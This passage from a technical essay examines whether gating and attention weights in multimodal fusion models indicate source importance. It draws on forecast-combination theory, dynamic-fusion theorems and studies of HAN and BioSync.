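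| Value close to the average | Yes, with three or more sources. With two, both removal effects shrink together |
| Many weights, one output | Rarely for the combined vector, which has far more entries than there are sources, but possible for the final prediction |
| Mixing | Only if the sources exchange information before the gate |
| Bypass | Only if a source has another route to the output |
| Sign | Yes, since a source can count against the predicted class, but there are no other heads to cancel it |
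| Sinks | Possible when softmax forces the weights to sum to one, but unnecessary when each source has its own gate |
| Training | Yes. The artificial task above has the same structure, with segments in place of sources |

Scale is probably the most serious of these. When each source has its own gate, a weight of 0.8 on a vector gives the same result as a weight of 0.4 on the same vector at twice the length. The prediction error is the same in both cases, so training can divide a source's influence between the encoder and the gate in any proportion.

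For exactly two sources that share one gate, the arithmetic is kinder. With a single gate value g, the combined vector is g·h_v + (1 − g)·h_t. If someone removes one source and gives the other its full weight, the changes are

removing v: g (h_t − h_v)

removing t: (1 − g)(h_v − h_t)

The sizes of these changes are in the ratio g to 1 − g, whatever the scale of the two vectors, so for any single example, removing the source with the larger weight changes the combined vector more. When the sources agree, like the two thermometers, both changes are close to zero even if g is 0.95. The larger weight no longer guarantees the larger change if the experimenter replaces the missing source with zeros and leaves the gate alone, because the changes are then −g·h_v and −(1 − g)·h_t, which also depend on the scale of the vectors. Later layers can also respond more strongly to the smaller change.

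A gating weight can also understate a source's influence. The network computes the gate g from the sources themselves, so a source can affect the result by changing the gate. If a car's camera image is dark, the gate may give the camera a weight of 0.05 and the radar the rest. The dark image caused that shift, and a brighter one could have changed the prediction.

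## Should a source's weight follow the error of a model that has only that source?

Researchers can check gating weights over whole sources by comparing them with how well each source predicts alone, as Arevalo and colleagues did informally with their film model. They train a variant of the model on each source alone, then correlate the variants' errors with the fused model's average weights. A negative correlation means that sources with larger errors tend to have smaller weights, which researchers take as support for reading the weights as importance.

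The test assumes that a good model gives more weight to sources that predict better alone. We can check this assumption exactly for the simplest kind of fusion, a weighted average of predictions, because a formula gives the best weights. These weights depend on both the size of the sources' errors and how those errors are related.

### The best weights for a weighted average

Forecasters worked on this problem long before neural networks had gates. In *The Combination of Forecasts*, Bates and Granger (1969) looked for the weights that minimise the error of a combined forecast. One of their examples combines two forecasts of the passenger miles flown in 1953, and is reproduced in *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026). Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, counts them among the first to develop a general model for combining forecasts optimally. Bates and Granger considered only pairs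 of forecasts. Newbold and Granger extended the method to larger numbers in 1974, according to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022).

Suppose two sources predict the same quantity. Their errors average zero, so neither prediction is biased, and have variances σ₁² and σ₂² and correlation ρ. If the weights sum to one, the combined prediction is also unbiased, and the variance of its error is

w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + 2w₁w₂ρσ₁σ₂

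Replacing w₂ with 1 − w₁ and setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight for source 1:

w₁ = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

When the errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), each source's weight is proportional to 1/σ², the inverse of its error variance, which is the pattern the single-source test checks for. For example, two sources with error variances of 1 and 3 would have weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

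Correlated errors change the sizes of the two weights but not their order. The formulas for the weights differ only in the numerator, where w₁ has σ₂² and w₂ has σ₁², so the source with the smaller error always gets the larger weight. The worse source's weight can even be negative. If the error variances are 1 and 4 and the correlation is 0.9, the best weights are 1.57 and −0.57. The second source's error is largely a magnified copy of the first's, so subtracting some of the second source's prediction cancels much of the shared error. The combination has an error variance of 0.54, compared with 1 for the better source alone. A softmax gate cannot produce a negative weight, so it would have to ignore the second source and lose this gain.

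For any number of sources, the best weights are

w = Σ⁻¹1 / (1ᵀΣ⁻¹1)

where Σ is the matrix of the errors' variances and covariances and 1 is a column of ones. With these weights, every source's error has the same covariance with the combined error. If one source's error had a smaller covariance than the others, shifting some weight to that source would improve the combination. A source can therefore earn a large weight either by making small errors or by making errors that the other sources don't share.

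### When the worst source deserves the most weight

With three sources, the one with the largest error on its own can get the largest weight. Suppose A and B each have an error variance of 1, and their errors have a correlation of 0.9. C has an error variance of 1.5, and its errors are independent of theirs. Before rescaling, the formula gives A and B 1/(1 + 0.9) = 0.526 each and gives C 1/1.5 = 0.667. Dividing by their sum, 1.719, gives weights of 0.306 each for A and B and 0.388 for C.

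| Source | Stand-alone error | Best weight | Error without it, refitted | Error without it, old weights rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.306 | 0.600 | 0.663 |
| B | 1 | 0.306 | 0.600 | 0.663 |
| C | 1.5 | 0.388 | 0.950 | 0.950 |

The error with all three sources is 0.582. Removing A hardly raises it if the weights are refitted, because B contains most of the same information. Removing C raises it much more, with or without refitting. So the source with the largest weight is also the one whose removal raises the error most. But the correlation between the weights and the stand-alone errors is +1, the worst possible score on the single-source test.

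C has the largest weight because A and B split theirs. Averaged together, A and B are equivalent to one source with an error variance of 0.95, and their combined weight of 0.612 is well above C's. In this example, C has the largest weight whenever the correlation between A's and B's errors is above 0.5. If A and B were two cameras and the designer had treated them as a single source called "vision", the weights would have passed the test, so the result can depend on how the designer divides the inputs into sources.

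A model could pass the test by ignoring the correlation. *High-dimensional point forecast combinations for emergency department demand* (2025) describes a popular scheme of this kind, also due to Bates and Granger, which gives larger weights to forecasts with smaller errors and ignores correlations between them. Here are three ways to weight A, B and C:

| Weights | A | B | C | Error of the combination |
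|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.306 | 0.306 | 0.388 | 0.582 |
| Equal | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.589 |
| Inverse error variance | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.628 |

The weights that pass the test are the worst of the three. Modern fusion methods may have a similar weakness. *General Incomplete Multimodal Learning via Dynamic Quality Perception* (2026) argues that methods that weight sources by salience, including attention, tend to favour dominant sources and underuse weaker ones that would complement them. *Multimodal Negative Learning* (2025) likewise describes fusion methods that give more weight to confident sources and less to weak ones. A strong negative correlation between a source's weight and the error of a model that has only that source could be a sign of this problem.

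Equal weights do almost as well as the best ones here, which also limits what we can infer from learned weights. If very different weights produce nearly the same error, training does little to push them toward the best ones. A related problem in forecasting is the forecast combination puzzle: weights that are optimal in theory often perform worse than a simple average on new data, because forecasters have to estimate the errors' variances and covariances from limited data.

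### Sources that are useless alone

Judging a source by its stand-alone error overstates its value when other sources carry the same information, and can understate its value when sources interact. The lamp with two switches was one example of interaction, and a label that depends on the product of two sources is another.

Let sources P and Q each be +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of each other, and let the label be P × Q. A third source, R, matches the label in 70% of examples. A model with only P or only Q can do no better than chance, while a model with only R is wrong 30% of the time. An ideal fused model multiplies P by Q, which always gives the correct label, so it does not need R.

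| Source | Stand-alone error | Error after shuffling it in the ideal model | Error of the best model refitted without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| Q | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| R | 30% | 0% | 0% |

If the ideal model gives P and Q a weight of 0.5 each and R a weight of zero, its weights again have a correlation of +1 with the stand-alone errors. A gated model can work with these weights because the weighted average of P and Q is +1 or −1 when they match and 0 when they differ, and a later layer can turn that average into the right label.

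The best weights also depend on where fusion takes place. In late fusion, each source has its own classifier and the model averages the classifiers' outputs. The classifiers for P and Q provide no useful information about the label, so the best late-fusion model relies only on R and is wrong 30% of the time. The more accurate design needs the opposite weights on the same data, so the single-source test would accept the late-fusion model's weights and reject those of the more accurate model.

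### The variant is a different network

Even without redundancy or interaction, a model trained on a single source may be a poor guide to what the fused model gets from that source, because training the sources together changes what their encoders learn. The survey *Multimodal Fusion on Low-quality Data* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments by Peng and colleagues in which the encoders in a jointly trained model produced worse representations than encoders trained alone, although the joint model performed better overall. The dominant source's encoder degraded less. In VGGSound, a collection of videos chosen for their sounds, the audio encoder degraded less than the video encoder.

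Two sources could have equal stand-alone errors even though one has a poorly trained encoder in the fused model. A low weight on that source might then be sensible. A researcher can reduce this problem by freezing the fused model's encoders, training a small classifier on each encoder's output, and using those classifiers' errors instead of the stand-alone errors. This measures the information available at the gate, but it still considers one source at a time, so it misses redundancy and interaction between sources.

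### A theorem about weights and losses

*Provable Dynamic Fusion for Low-Quality Multimodal Data* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) contains a theorem that gives some support to the idea that weights should fall as errors rise. However, the theorem is about how one source's weight varies with its loss from example to example, while the single-source test compares average weights and errors between sources.

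The theorem covers late fusion with two classes. Each source m has a classifier fₘ, and the fused output is a weighted sum of the classifiers' outputs. In static fusion the weights are constants, and in dynamic fusion the model computes them separately for each example. The loss is the logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(−y·f)), where the label y is +1 or −1.

The proof has three steps. The logistic loss is convex, so the loss of a weighted average is at most the weighted average of the losses:

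ℓ(w₁f₁ + … + w_M f_M) ≤ w₁ℓ₁ + … + w_M ℓ_M

Next, the average of each product on the right splits into two parts:

E[wₘℓₘ] = E[wₘ] E[ℓₘ] + Cov(wₘ, ℓₘ)

The covariance is negative when the weight tends to be low on examples where the source's loss is high. Finally, a standard result from learning theory limits each classifier's expected loss on new data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the fused model's expected loss on new data is then at most

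Σ E[wₘ] (Êₘ + Rₘ) + Σ Cov(wₘ, ℓₘ) + M √(ln(1/δ) / 2N)

Êₘ is the classifier's average loss on the training data, Rₘ measures how flexible the classifier is, M is the number of sources and N is the number of training examples.

In static fusion the weights never change, so their covariances with the losses are zero. Zhang and Wu's theorem compares static fusion with dynamic fusion that has the same average weights and equally good classifiers. If no source's weight is positively correlated with its loss, the upper bound for dynamic fusion is no higher than the bound for static fusion.

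For example, a car with a camera and a radar might make half its journeys by day and half at night. The camera's loss is 0.2 by day and 1.0 at night, and the radar's is always 0.5. A gate gives the camera a weight of 0.8 by day and 0.4 at night, and gives the radar the rest. The weighted average of the losses is 0.26 by day and 0.70 at night, or 0.48 overall. If the weights were fixed at their averages of 0.6 and 0.4, the overall average would be 0.56. The difference of 0.08 equals the size of the negative covariance between the camera's weight and its loss.

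### What the theorem leaves open

The negative correlation is a condition of the theorem, and the proof doesn't show that training will produce it. The theorem describes how weights should behave if a designer wants a lower bound. It doesn't establish what a learned weight means, and the argument doesn't cover how the model responds to losing a source.

The proof also compares two upper limits on the loss, and the model with the lower limit can still have the higher loss. Zhang and Wei's survey concludes that dynamic fusion of this kind generalises better, which is more than the proof shows. In their 2023 experiments, Zhang, Wu and colleagues found that their dynamic method matched or beat static late fusion on four datasets at every noise level. But Cao, Xia and colleagues reran the comparison in *Predictive Dynamic Fusion* (2024) on one of those datasets, which contains colour and depth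 images of indoor scenes. Static late fusion did slightly better at all three noise levels. Without noise, its accuracy was 70.0%, compared with 69.5% for the dynamic method.

The convexity step discards the benefit of averaging independent errors, which was the reason to give C so much weight. Squared error is also convex, so the same step applies to A, B and C. For the best weights, it gives an upper limit of 0.612 × 1 + 0.388 × 1.5 = 1.19, although the actual error is 0.58. Dropping C lowers the limit to 1 but raises the actual error to at least 0.95. Choosing average weights to minimise such a limit would favour the source with the smallest stand-alone error, even when that makes the model worse.

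The convexity step also requires weights that are non-negative and sum to one, a condition the theorem does not state. If two classifiers both give the correct class an output of 2, each has a loss of 0.13. With weights of 0.1 each, the fused output is 0.4 and its loss is 0.51, while the weighted sum of the individual losses is 0.03. Zhang and Wu's method uses each source's uncertainty to compute that source's weight separately, and its formula does not make the weights sum to one.

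Cao and colleagues use softmax weights, which satisfy the condition. They argue that a negative covariance between a source's weight and its own loss does not guarantee a lower bound, because the other terms can change too. They conclude that a source's weight should also rise when the other sources' losses rise. For weights that sum to one, the two requirements are closely linked, because any weight that one source loses must go to the others. Cao and colleagues' whole covariance term therefore reduces to the same sum, Σ Cov(wₘ, ℓₘ), that Zhang and Wu had. With two sources, the two requirements are equivalent. Their bound differs from Zhang and Wu's in replacing the weighted training losses with an unweighted sum, which no longer depends on the weights but makes the bound looser.

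A later theorem, in *Adaptive Context Matters* (2026), relates the weights to a marginal gain instead of a source's own loss, which is closer to the question of what a source adds. The paper uses several kinds of guidance to sharpen low-resolution images. In the ordinary sense, a source's marginal gain is how much it improves on what the other sources already provide. In the example above, this is largest for C and zero for R.

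### Four different correlations

"The weights correlate negatively with the errors" can describe at least four different findings:

| Where the variation comes from | Data points | What a negative correlation means |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | One average weight and one error per source | Sources that predict better alone get more weight |
| Samples | One source's weight and loss on each example | The source gets less weight on examples it handles badly |
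| Training seeds | One source's average weight and error in each retrained model | The source gets more weight in runs that learn it better |
| Corruption levels | One source's weight and error at each level of added noise | The source gets less weight as its data get worse |

These correlations can have opposite signs in the same model. The camera in the car has a lower weight at night, when its loss is higher, so the correlation across samples is negative. But the camera has both a higher average loss than the radar (0.6 compared with 0.5) and a higher average weight (0.6 compared with 0.4), so the correlation across sources is positive. Showing that a gate gives the camera less weight when its images are bad therefore doesn't show that the gate gives more weight to the better sensor.

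The theorem concerns correlations across samples. Zhang, Wu and colleagues measured these on a dataset of food photographs with accompanying text. The absolute correlation between weight and loss was 0.50 on clean data, 0.65 with moderate noise in half of the sources, and 0.74 with strong noise. Their procedure trains the weights to follow the loss, so these figures show that the procedure works, not that gates learn the relationship without it. Noise may also raise the correlation by making the quality of the data vary more. A weak correlation across samples doesn't necessarily mean the weights are bad. If an example is equally hard for every source, all the losses rise, but weights that sum to one cannot all fall.

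Suppose a researcher trains the fused model and a separate camera-only variant with each of ten random seeds. The camera-only variant with seed 7 may have a low error because of a lucky start, but the fused model with seed 7 has its own camera encoder and does not benefit from that luck. Even an ideal gate's weights might then show no correlation with the camera-only errors. Measuring the error of the encoder inside each fused model makes more sense. Cao and colleagues used seeds to train 50 models for each way of computing weights, then counted how many had a negative total covariance across samples. On clean data, more than half did when the weights were based only on each source's own confidence, and taking the other sources into account raised that share. So even weights designed to have a negative covariance did not have one in every model.

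Of the four designs, only adding noise to a source deliberately changes its quality, so it is the best test of whether the gate responds to quality. *Unbiased Dynamic Multimodal Fusion* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added increasing noise to the video in recordings of actors expressing emotions. Probabilistic embedding, a common method that estimates uncertainty from the spread of a source's representation, barely changed the video's weight until the noise level reached about 4. Above 10, when the video was extremely corrupted, it still gave the video considerable weight. A single correlation over the whole noise range could be strong despite both problems.

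Wei and colleagues also distinguish the gate's weight from the network's dependence on a source, which they measure by the removal effect. According to their analysis, networks depend more on sources that are easy to learn, so the gate can lower the weight of a hard-to-learn source that the network already uses little. With noisy video, dynamic fusion could do worse than static fusion. Their remedy includes dividing each source's weight by the network's dependence on it. If two sources are equally uncertain, the one the network depends on more then gets the smaller weight, so reading the weights as reliance would rank the two in the wrong order.

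### How easily a few sources line up by chance

A correlation across sources has one data point per source, and many models have only two or three sources. If the weights are unrelated to the errors, every ordering of the weights is equally likely. Two sources then fall into the predicted order, with the larger weight on the source with the smaller error, half the time. Three sources do so one time in six, because only one of their six possible orders is the exact reverse of the order of the errors.

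| Number of sources | Possible orders | Chance of the predicted order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 6 | 16.7% |
| 4 | 24 | 4.2% |
| 5 | 120 | 0.8% |

A test of rank order cannot reach significance at the usual 5% level with fewer than four sources, even if the order is exactly as predicted. With four sources, the result is significant only if every source is in its predicted place.

Using the actual values instead of the ranks hardly helps. With two sources, the ordinary correlation coefficient is always +1 or −1, unless the weights or the errors are equal. With three sources, unrelated and normally distributed values produce a correlation of −0.9 or stronger about 14% of the time. The correlation must be stronger than −0.988 to be significant at the 5% level, even in a one-sided test for a negative correlation.

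Finding the sources in exactly the predicted order is still some evidence of a connection between weights and errors. If a real connection would produce that order 60% of the time with three sources, observing it multiplies the odds of a connection by 0.6 ÷ 0.167, or 3.6. With two sources, if a real connection would produce the predicted order 80% of the time, the factor is only 1.6. In both cases, the connection is with stand-alone error, which A, B and C show can differ greatly from reliance.

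With three sources and ten seeds, a correlation over all 30 pairs of weights and errors may look highly significant, yet the 30 pairs may contain little more information about the order of the sources than the three from the first run. Retraining the model does not add sources, and if the gate gives text a high weight in the first run because the text representation is conveniently scaled, it will probably do so in the other nine runs as well.

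Additional datasets help more, provided they are reasonably independent. Three sources would fall into the predicted order on two unrelated datasets by chance only one time in 36. Two datasets that both consist of text, sound and video are less independent. If text is the best single source in both, and the same design tends to give text a large weight for some other reason, then success on the first dataset makes success on the second likely. A researcher can check for this by adding noise to the text, retraining the model and its variants, and seeing whether the order of the weights changes along with the order of the errors.

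## What have tests on models with several sources found?

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *Heterogeneous Graph Attention Network*, reported that HAN, their network for graph data, gave more weight to the sources that gave better results when used alone. This early result supports reading source weights as a measure of importance.

A film database is a graph with several kinds of nodes, such as films, actors and directors. Two films can be connected because they share an actor or because they share a director. Each such chain of links is a meta-path, and HAN treats each meta-path as a source. For each source, an inner attention layer weighs a film's neighbours and produces a vector for the film. An outer layer then gives source p the score

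wₚ = average over all nodes i of q · tanh(W zᵢ,ₚ + b)

where zᵢ,ₚ is node i's vector from source p, and q, W and b are learned. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the network adds up the weighted vectors. Because the score is an average over all nodes, HAN has a single weight per source for the whole dataset. This removes the question of how to average the weights over examples.

### Five relations on two datasets

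Wang and colleagues wrote that a higher weight means a more important meta-path and checked this on two datasets. DBLP, a computer science bibliography, has 4,057 authors in four research areas. Its three meta-paths connect authors who wrote a paper together, published at the same conference or used the same terms. ACM has 3,025 papers in three fields, connected by shared authors or shared subjects. For each meta-path, they clustered the authors or papers and measured how well the clusters matched the true classes.

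"Heterogeneous Graph Attention Network" reports a positive correlation between a meta-path's attention weight and how well the model performs with that meta-path alone, but gives no coefficient. On DBLP, the meta-path linking authors through conferences had the largest weight. On ACM, the largest weight went to the meta-path linking papers by shared authors, which performed slightly better alone than the one linking papers by shared subjects. Even if the weights of the three meta-paths on DBLP and the two on ACM all followed the order of performance alone, unrelated weights would produce that result one time in 12.

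The DBLP test was also easy. Wang and colleagues had assigned each author to a research area according to the conferences to which that author submitted papers, so the conference path nearly reproduces the labels. The result shows that the outer layer can find a dominant source, as the gate of Arevalo and colleagues did in their coin-flip data. ACM tests finer distinctions because its two sources were nearly equally good, but two sources will fall in the predicted order by chance half the time. Wang and colleagues also do not say whether they trained a separate network for each meta-path or clustered the vectors inside the fused one.

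They also tested a version of HAN that gives all meta-paths equal weight. The classification scores below are F-scores averaged over classes and over four sizes of training set. The clustering scores are normalised mutual information, where 100 is a perfect match.

| Dataset | Classification, equal weights | Classification, learned weights | Clustering, equal weights | Clustering, learned weights |
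|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | 89.7 | 89.8 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
| DBLP | 92.3 | 92.6 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| IMDB | 51.4 | 52.8 | 10.3 | 10.9 |

Wang and colleagues write that weighting the DBLP paths equally lowers performance significantly. In classification, the drop was only about 0.4 points, although the conference path was supposed to matter far more than the others on this dataset. With equal weights, that path still has a third of the total weight, and training can make up for the reduction by making its vectors longer.

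### The same network over 100 training runs

Jiang, Ali and colleagues (2026) ran a different test on HAN in *Is Meta-Path Attention an Explanation?* They trained HAN with 100 random seeds on each of three datasets, using two meta-paths per dataset. They recorded each source's weight and gradient-based contribution in every run, then calculated the rank correlation between the two across runs.

To measure each source's contribution, they gave each source its own copy of the node features and computed the gradient of the loss with respect to each copy. They added up the sizes of the gradients over a node's neighbourhood, converted the totals for the two sources into shares, and averaged the shares over the test nodes. The two sources' weights sum to one, as do their shares, so the correlation between weights and shares is the same for either source.

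Jiang and colleagues repeated the test with HAN-GCN, a version of HAN that replaces the inner attention layer with a simpler one that doesn't learn attention weights for the neighbours. HAN's inner layer can give more weight to useful neighbours within a source, and they wanted to separate that effect from the weighting of whole sources.

| Dataset | HAN, Spearman's rho | HAN, Kendall's tau | HAN-GCN, Spearman's rho | HAN-GCN, Kendall's tau |
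|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.872 | 0.700 | 0.961 | 0.860 |
| ACM | 0.618 | 0.439 | 0.562 | 0.414 |
| DBLP | 0.069 | 0.053 | 0.793 | 0.601 |

On IMDB, the weights and the contributions put 85% of the pairs of runs in the same order. On DBLP with the original HAN, the figure was 53%, hardly better than chance. With a hundred runs, the 95% confidence interval for rho there extends from about −0.13 to 0.26, which rules out a strong correlation. Replacing the inner layer raised the correlation a lot on DBLP and somewhat on IMDB, but lowered it slightly on ACM.

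These correlations are calculated across training seeds, so they address a different question from the one Wang and colleagues asked. Suppose the first source has weights of 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70 in three runs, and contributions of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30. Rho is 1, yet in every run the first source has the larger weight and the smaller contribution. Jiang and colleagues note that their measure captures consistency and not necessarily correctness.

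Conversely, rho can be close to zero even when the weights identify the more important source in every run. This happens if, for example, every run gives the conference path a weight of about 0.9 and a contribution of about 0.85, and the small differences between runs are pure noise.

### Does a small spread of weights explain the DBLP result?

Some algebra helps to answer this. The loss depends on the sources through the weighted sum β₁Z₁ + β₂Z₂, so the gradient for each source contains its own weight as a factor. If we set aside the features' effect on the weights themselves, the ratio of the two contributions is roughly

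S₁ / S₂ ≈ (β₁ / β₂) × (k₁ / k₂)

where k₁ and k₂ measure how strongly each source's vector responds to its features, in the directions that the classifier uses. Some agreement between weights and contributions is therefore built in, as it was for the simple text encoder in the experiments of Jain and Wallace.

The strength of the correlation across runs depends on whether the ratio of the weights or k₁/k₂ varies more. If β₁ only ranges from 0.78 to 0.82, the ratio of the weights changes by a factor of about 1.3. If k₁/k₂ changes by a factor of 2 between the same runs, it will largely determine the order of the contributions, and the correlation will be weak. When the logarithms of the two ratios vary independently and are roughly normal, a correlation of 0.07 means that the spread of the log weight ratio is about a fourteenth of the spread of log(k₁/k₂). The IMDB correlation of 0.87 would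 require the spread of the log weight ratio to be 1.8 times that of log(k₁/k₂).

A small spread could therefore explain the DBLP result, but so could differences between runs that cancel out. Training can divide a source's influence between the encoder and the gate in any proportion, so runs with a larger weight on the conference path may also have a weaker response from its encoder. The weights could then differ widely from run to run while the contributions stayed the same, and a weight from any single run would be of little use.

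Jiang and colleagues plot the average weights with their standard deviations, but they do not test either explanation. They emphasise the inner attention layer, which can select good neighbours within a source that has a low weight. The higher correlation with HAN-GCN supports this explanation for DBLP. It doesn't rule out a small spread in the outer weights, because changing the inner layer may also have changed how much they vary. Plotting the weight against the contribution for all 100 runs would show whether the points form a tight cluster or a wide horizontal band.

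The gradient is also a questionable standard on DBLP. Jiang and colleagues tested how well predictions survived when they kept only the nodes with the largest gradients, and how much predictions changed when they removed those nodes. With HAN on ACM, the gradient ranking scored 97.6 on the first test and 32.2 on the second, compared with 89.2 and 3.8 for random nodes. With HAN-GCN on DBLP, both rankings scored 93.6 on the first test, and the gradient ranking scored only 7.2 on the second, compared with 6.4 for random nodes. The correlation of 0.793, also for HAN-GCN on DBLP, therefore measures agreement with a ranking that barely beat random selection. However, these tests concerned nodes within a source, and gradients might compare whole sources better than they rank nodes.

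### Forcing the weights

Jiang and colleagues also changed the weights directly. They put all the weight on one meta-path, then on the other, then divided it equally, and measured classification scores over five runs. On ACM and DBLP, scores with all the weight on the stronger path nearly matched those with the learned weights, while scores with all of it on the weaker path were substantially lower.

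This makes the low DBLP correlation less alarming. The two sources clearly differ in usefulness there, and Wang and colleagues had found the largest weight on the conference path. If that ordering holds in most runs, the weights will usually identify which source matters more. But between two trained networks, the one with the larger conference weight will rely more on conferences only about half the time, judged by the gradients.

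IMDB has the reverse combination. HAN-GCN put nearly all the weight on one meta-path, but weighting the meta-paths equally gave better scores. This setting also had the highest correlation in the table, 0.961. The weights may accurately describe what this network relies on, since a network can rely too much on one source. They would then be a poor guide to which sources contain useful information, and an analyst who wants to learn about films would probably use them for that purpose.

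Jiang and colleagues do not say whether they retrained the network after fixing the weights. If they did not, putting all the weight on one source measures the effect of removing the other from the trained network. If they did, it measures how well each source predicts alone, with encoders that have adapted to the task. Retraining also affects how to interpret the IMDB result, because equal weights might work only for a network trained with them.

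### Four sensors with nearly equal weights

The weights in HAN differed between sources, but *BioSync* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, Montgomery and Tavakkoli, 2026) describes a network whose weights hardly differed. BioSync combines summary features from four sources, namely heart rate variability, electrical brain activity (EEG), movement recorded at the wrist, and speech. It is meant to detect early cognitive decline, although the tests of its weights used artificial data.

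BioSync turns each source into a vector of eight numbers. A transformer layer combines them, and an extra token attends to all four. Its attention weights, averaged over two heads and rescaled to sum to one, are the source weights. A second route sends all the features straight to the output through a linear formula:

prediction = logistic(w_deep · z + w_wide · x + b)

Here z is the transformer layer's output and x is the list of all 22 features, so a source can influence the prediction even if its attention weight is zero.

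The researchers had a theoretical reason to expect informative weights, because they thought attention might learn something like inverse-variance weights and adapt them to each person. Inverse-variance weights are best when the sensors' errors are independent.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi and colleagues generated data under seven assumptions, with eight datasets per assumption and 360 artificial people in each dataset. They trained BioSync, then replaced one source's features with their training averages and measured the fall in AUC without refitting the model. The table shows four of the seven cases.

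| Artificial data | Source | Attention weight | Fall in AUC when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One underlying condition | Heart | 0.250 | 0.024 |
| | EEG | 0.250 | 0.018 |
| | Movement | 0.250 | 0.018 |
| | Speech | 0.250 | 0.008 |
| Speech contains no information | Heart | 0.250 | 0.037 |
| | EEG | 0.250 | 0.026 |
| | Movement | 0.250 | 0.027 |
| | Speech | 0.250 | −0.002 |
| Different noise in each source | Heart | 0.250 | 0.034 |
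| | EEG | 0.250 | 0.010 |
| | Movement | 0.250 | 0.001 |
| | Speech | 0.250 | 0.015 |
| Condition affects a different set of sources in each person | Heart | 0.249 | 0.041 |
| | EEG | 0.250 | 0.023 |
| | Movement | 0.250 | 0.039 |
| | Speech | 0.251 | 0.023 |

Speech received a quarter of the weight even when it contained only noise. In the third case, the standard deviations of the sources' own noise were 0.8, 1.2, 1.8 and 0.6. Ignoring shared noise, weights proportional to the inverse variances would have ranged from about 0.06 for movement to 0.52 for speech.

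The average rank correlation between weights and removal effects ranged from −0.32 to +0.32 over the seven cases, with a mean of +0.07. Unrelated numbers would produce similar results, since a chance rank correlation for four sources has a standard deviation of 0.58, which gives an average over eight datasets a standard error of about 0.2. The correlations add little to what the table shows. When all the weights lie between 0.249 and 0.251, ranking them mostly ranks noise, and a test on such weights can't establish how a network with more varied weights would behave.

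The removal effects are not a perfect standard either. Because the data were artificial, the researchers knew how strong the signal in each source was. The rank correlation between signal strength and removal effect averaged only +0.37 and ranged from −0.10 to +0.85. Redundancy between sources would weaken this correlation even with unlimited data, since removing a strong source may have little effect if another source can replace it. A sample of 360 people also leaves a lot of sampling error.

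### Why BioSync's weights stayed equal

One reason is that the linear branch bypasses attention. In the seven cases above, the transformer branch accounted for only 11 to 29% of the variance in the output before the logistic function, and the linear branch alone was almost as accurate as the full model. The attention weights therefore apply to only a minor part of the computation, and adjusting them does little to reduce the training loss.

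The training method also matters. The researchers trained the model with plain gradient descent for 500 passes through the data. Afterwards, an individual's weights typically differed from the average by only about 0.02. They tried other settings on the data with one underlying condition.

| Training | Typical variation of a weight between people | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, 500 passes | 0.02 | 0.874 |
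| Same, with attention made more sensitive to the scores | 0.07 | 0.872 |
| Gradient descent, 2,000 passes | 0.04 | 0.832 |
| Adam, a faster optimiser, 1,000 passes | 0.09 | 0.769 |
| Adam, with more sensitive attention | 0.16 | 0.804 |

More variation in the weights did not improve accuracy. The weights in the second row varied about four times as much as those in the first, but the AUC was practically the same, so equal weights were not particularly important to the network's performance. The drops in AUC in the other rows could come from overfitting in the whole network, since longer training and a faster optimiser change much more than the attention weights.

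Equal weighting also works well on these data. The researchers trained a separate logistic regression on each source and averaged the four predictions. The average was more accurate than BioSync in all seven cases, with a mean AUC of 0.847 compared with 0.833. This is another example of the forecast combination puzzle, so equal weights in an accurate model do not show that the sources matter equally.

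### Corrupted recordings

Weights that are equal on clean data might still shift when a sensor fails. To test this, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi and colleagues divided each artificial recording into 48 windows and added bursts of interference that lasted six windows on average. In one experiment, the same bursts affected the heart and EEG data simultaneously, as might happen if a wristband slipped and an electrode moved during exercise. They trained the network on data with several levels of interference so it could learn to rely less on a corrupted source.

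The gate did not consistently give less weight to corrupted sources. The average weights stayed between 0.214 and 0.312. Among recordings with the same overall level of interference, the correlation between the corrupted fraction of a source and its weight was between −0.08 and +0.02 for heart data, and between +0.03 and +0.06 for EEG. If the gate responded to source quality, these correlations would be clearly negative.

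The way attention is computed suggests why. A source's key determines its score and is a linear function of features that average zero. Extra noise pushes the key in random directions, so it raises the score about as often as it lowers it. Noise also makes the value vector longer, because nothing fixes that vector's length. A corrupted source can therefore keep its usual weight and add a larger vector to the sum, even though the network should use it less.

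Good performance on corrupted data is not evidence of adaptive weights either. In an earlier version of the work, BioSync performed better on corrupted data from the four sources than a logistic regression on all the features. But the regression was trained on three corrupted copies of the data, while BioSync was trained with new corruption in each of its 500 passes. When the regression was given 100 copies, BioSync's advantage disappeared. But the advantage persisted on a second artificial dataset with only two sources, and the researchers did not establish why.

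### Two sources that are useful only together

The most instructive BioSync result comes from an eighth kind of data, in which a person's class depends on whether the heart and EEG signals have the same sign. Like the lamp's two switches, neither signal predicts the class alone. Movement and speech each carry a weaker signal that is predictive on its own. The table shows results for 1,440 people. The AUCs for movement and speech alone are the best possible values, calculated from how the data were generated, and those for the heart and EEG come from logistic regressions on 360 people.

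| | Heart | EEG | Movement | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC from this source alone | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| BioSync's attention weight | 0.255 | 0.254 | 0.245 | 0.246 |
| Fall in AUC when removed from BioSync | 0.069 | 0.068 | 0.045 | 0.028 |
| Fall in AUC when removed from a logistic regression | −0.001 | −0.001 | 0.115 | 0.065 |

The two sources that are close to useless alone have the largest removal effects in BioSync, and their weights are slightly larger than those of the other two. The weights therefore correctly identify the two sources BioSync relies on most, although the result of a single-source test would count as evidence against them because these sources perform worst alone.

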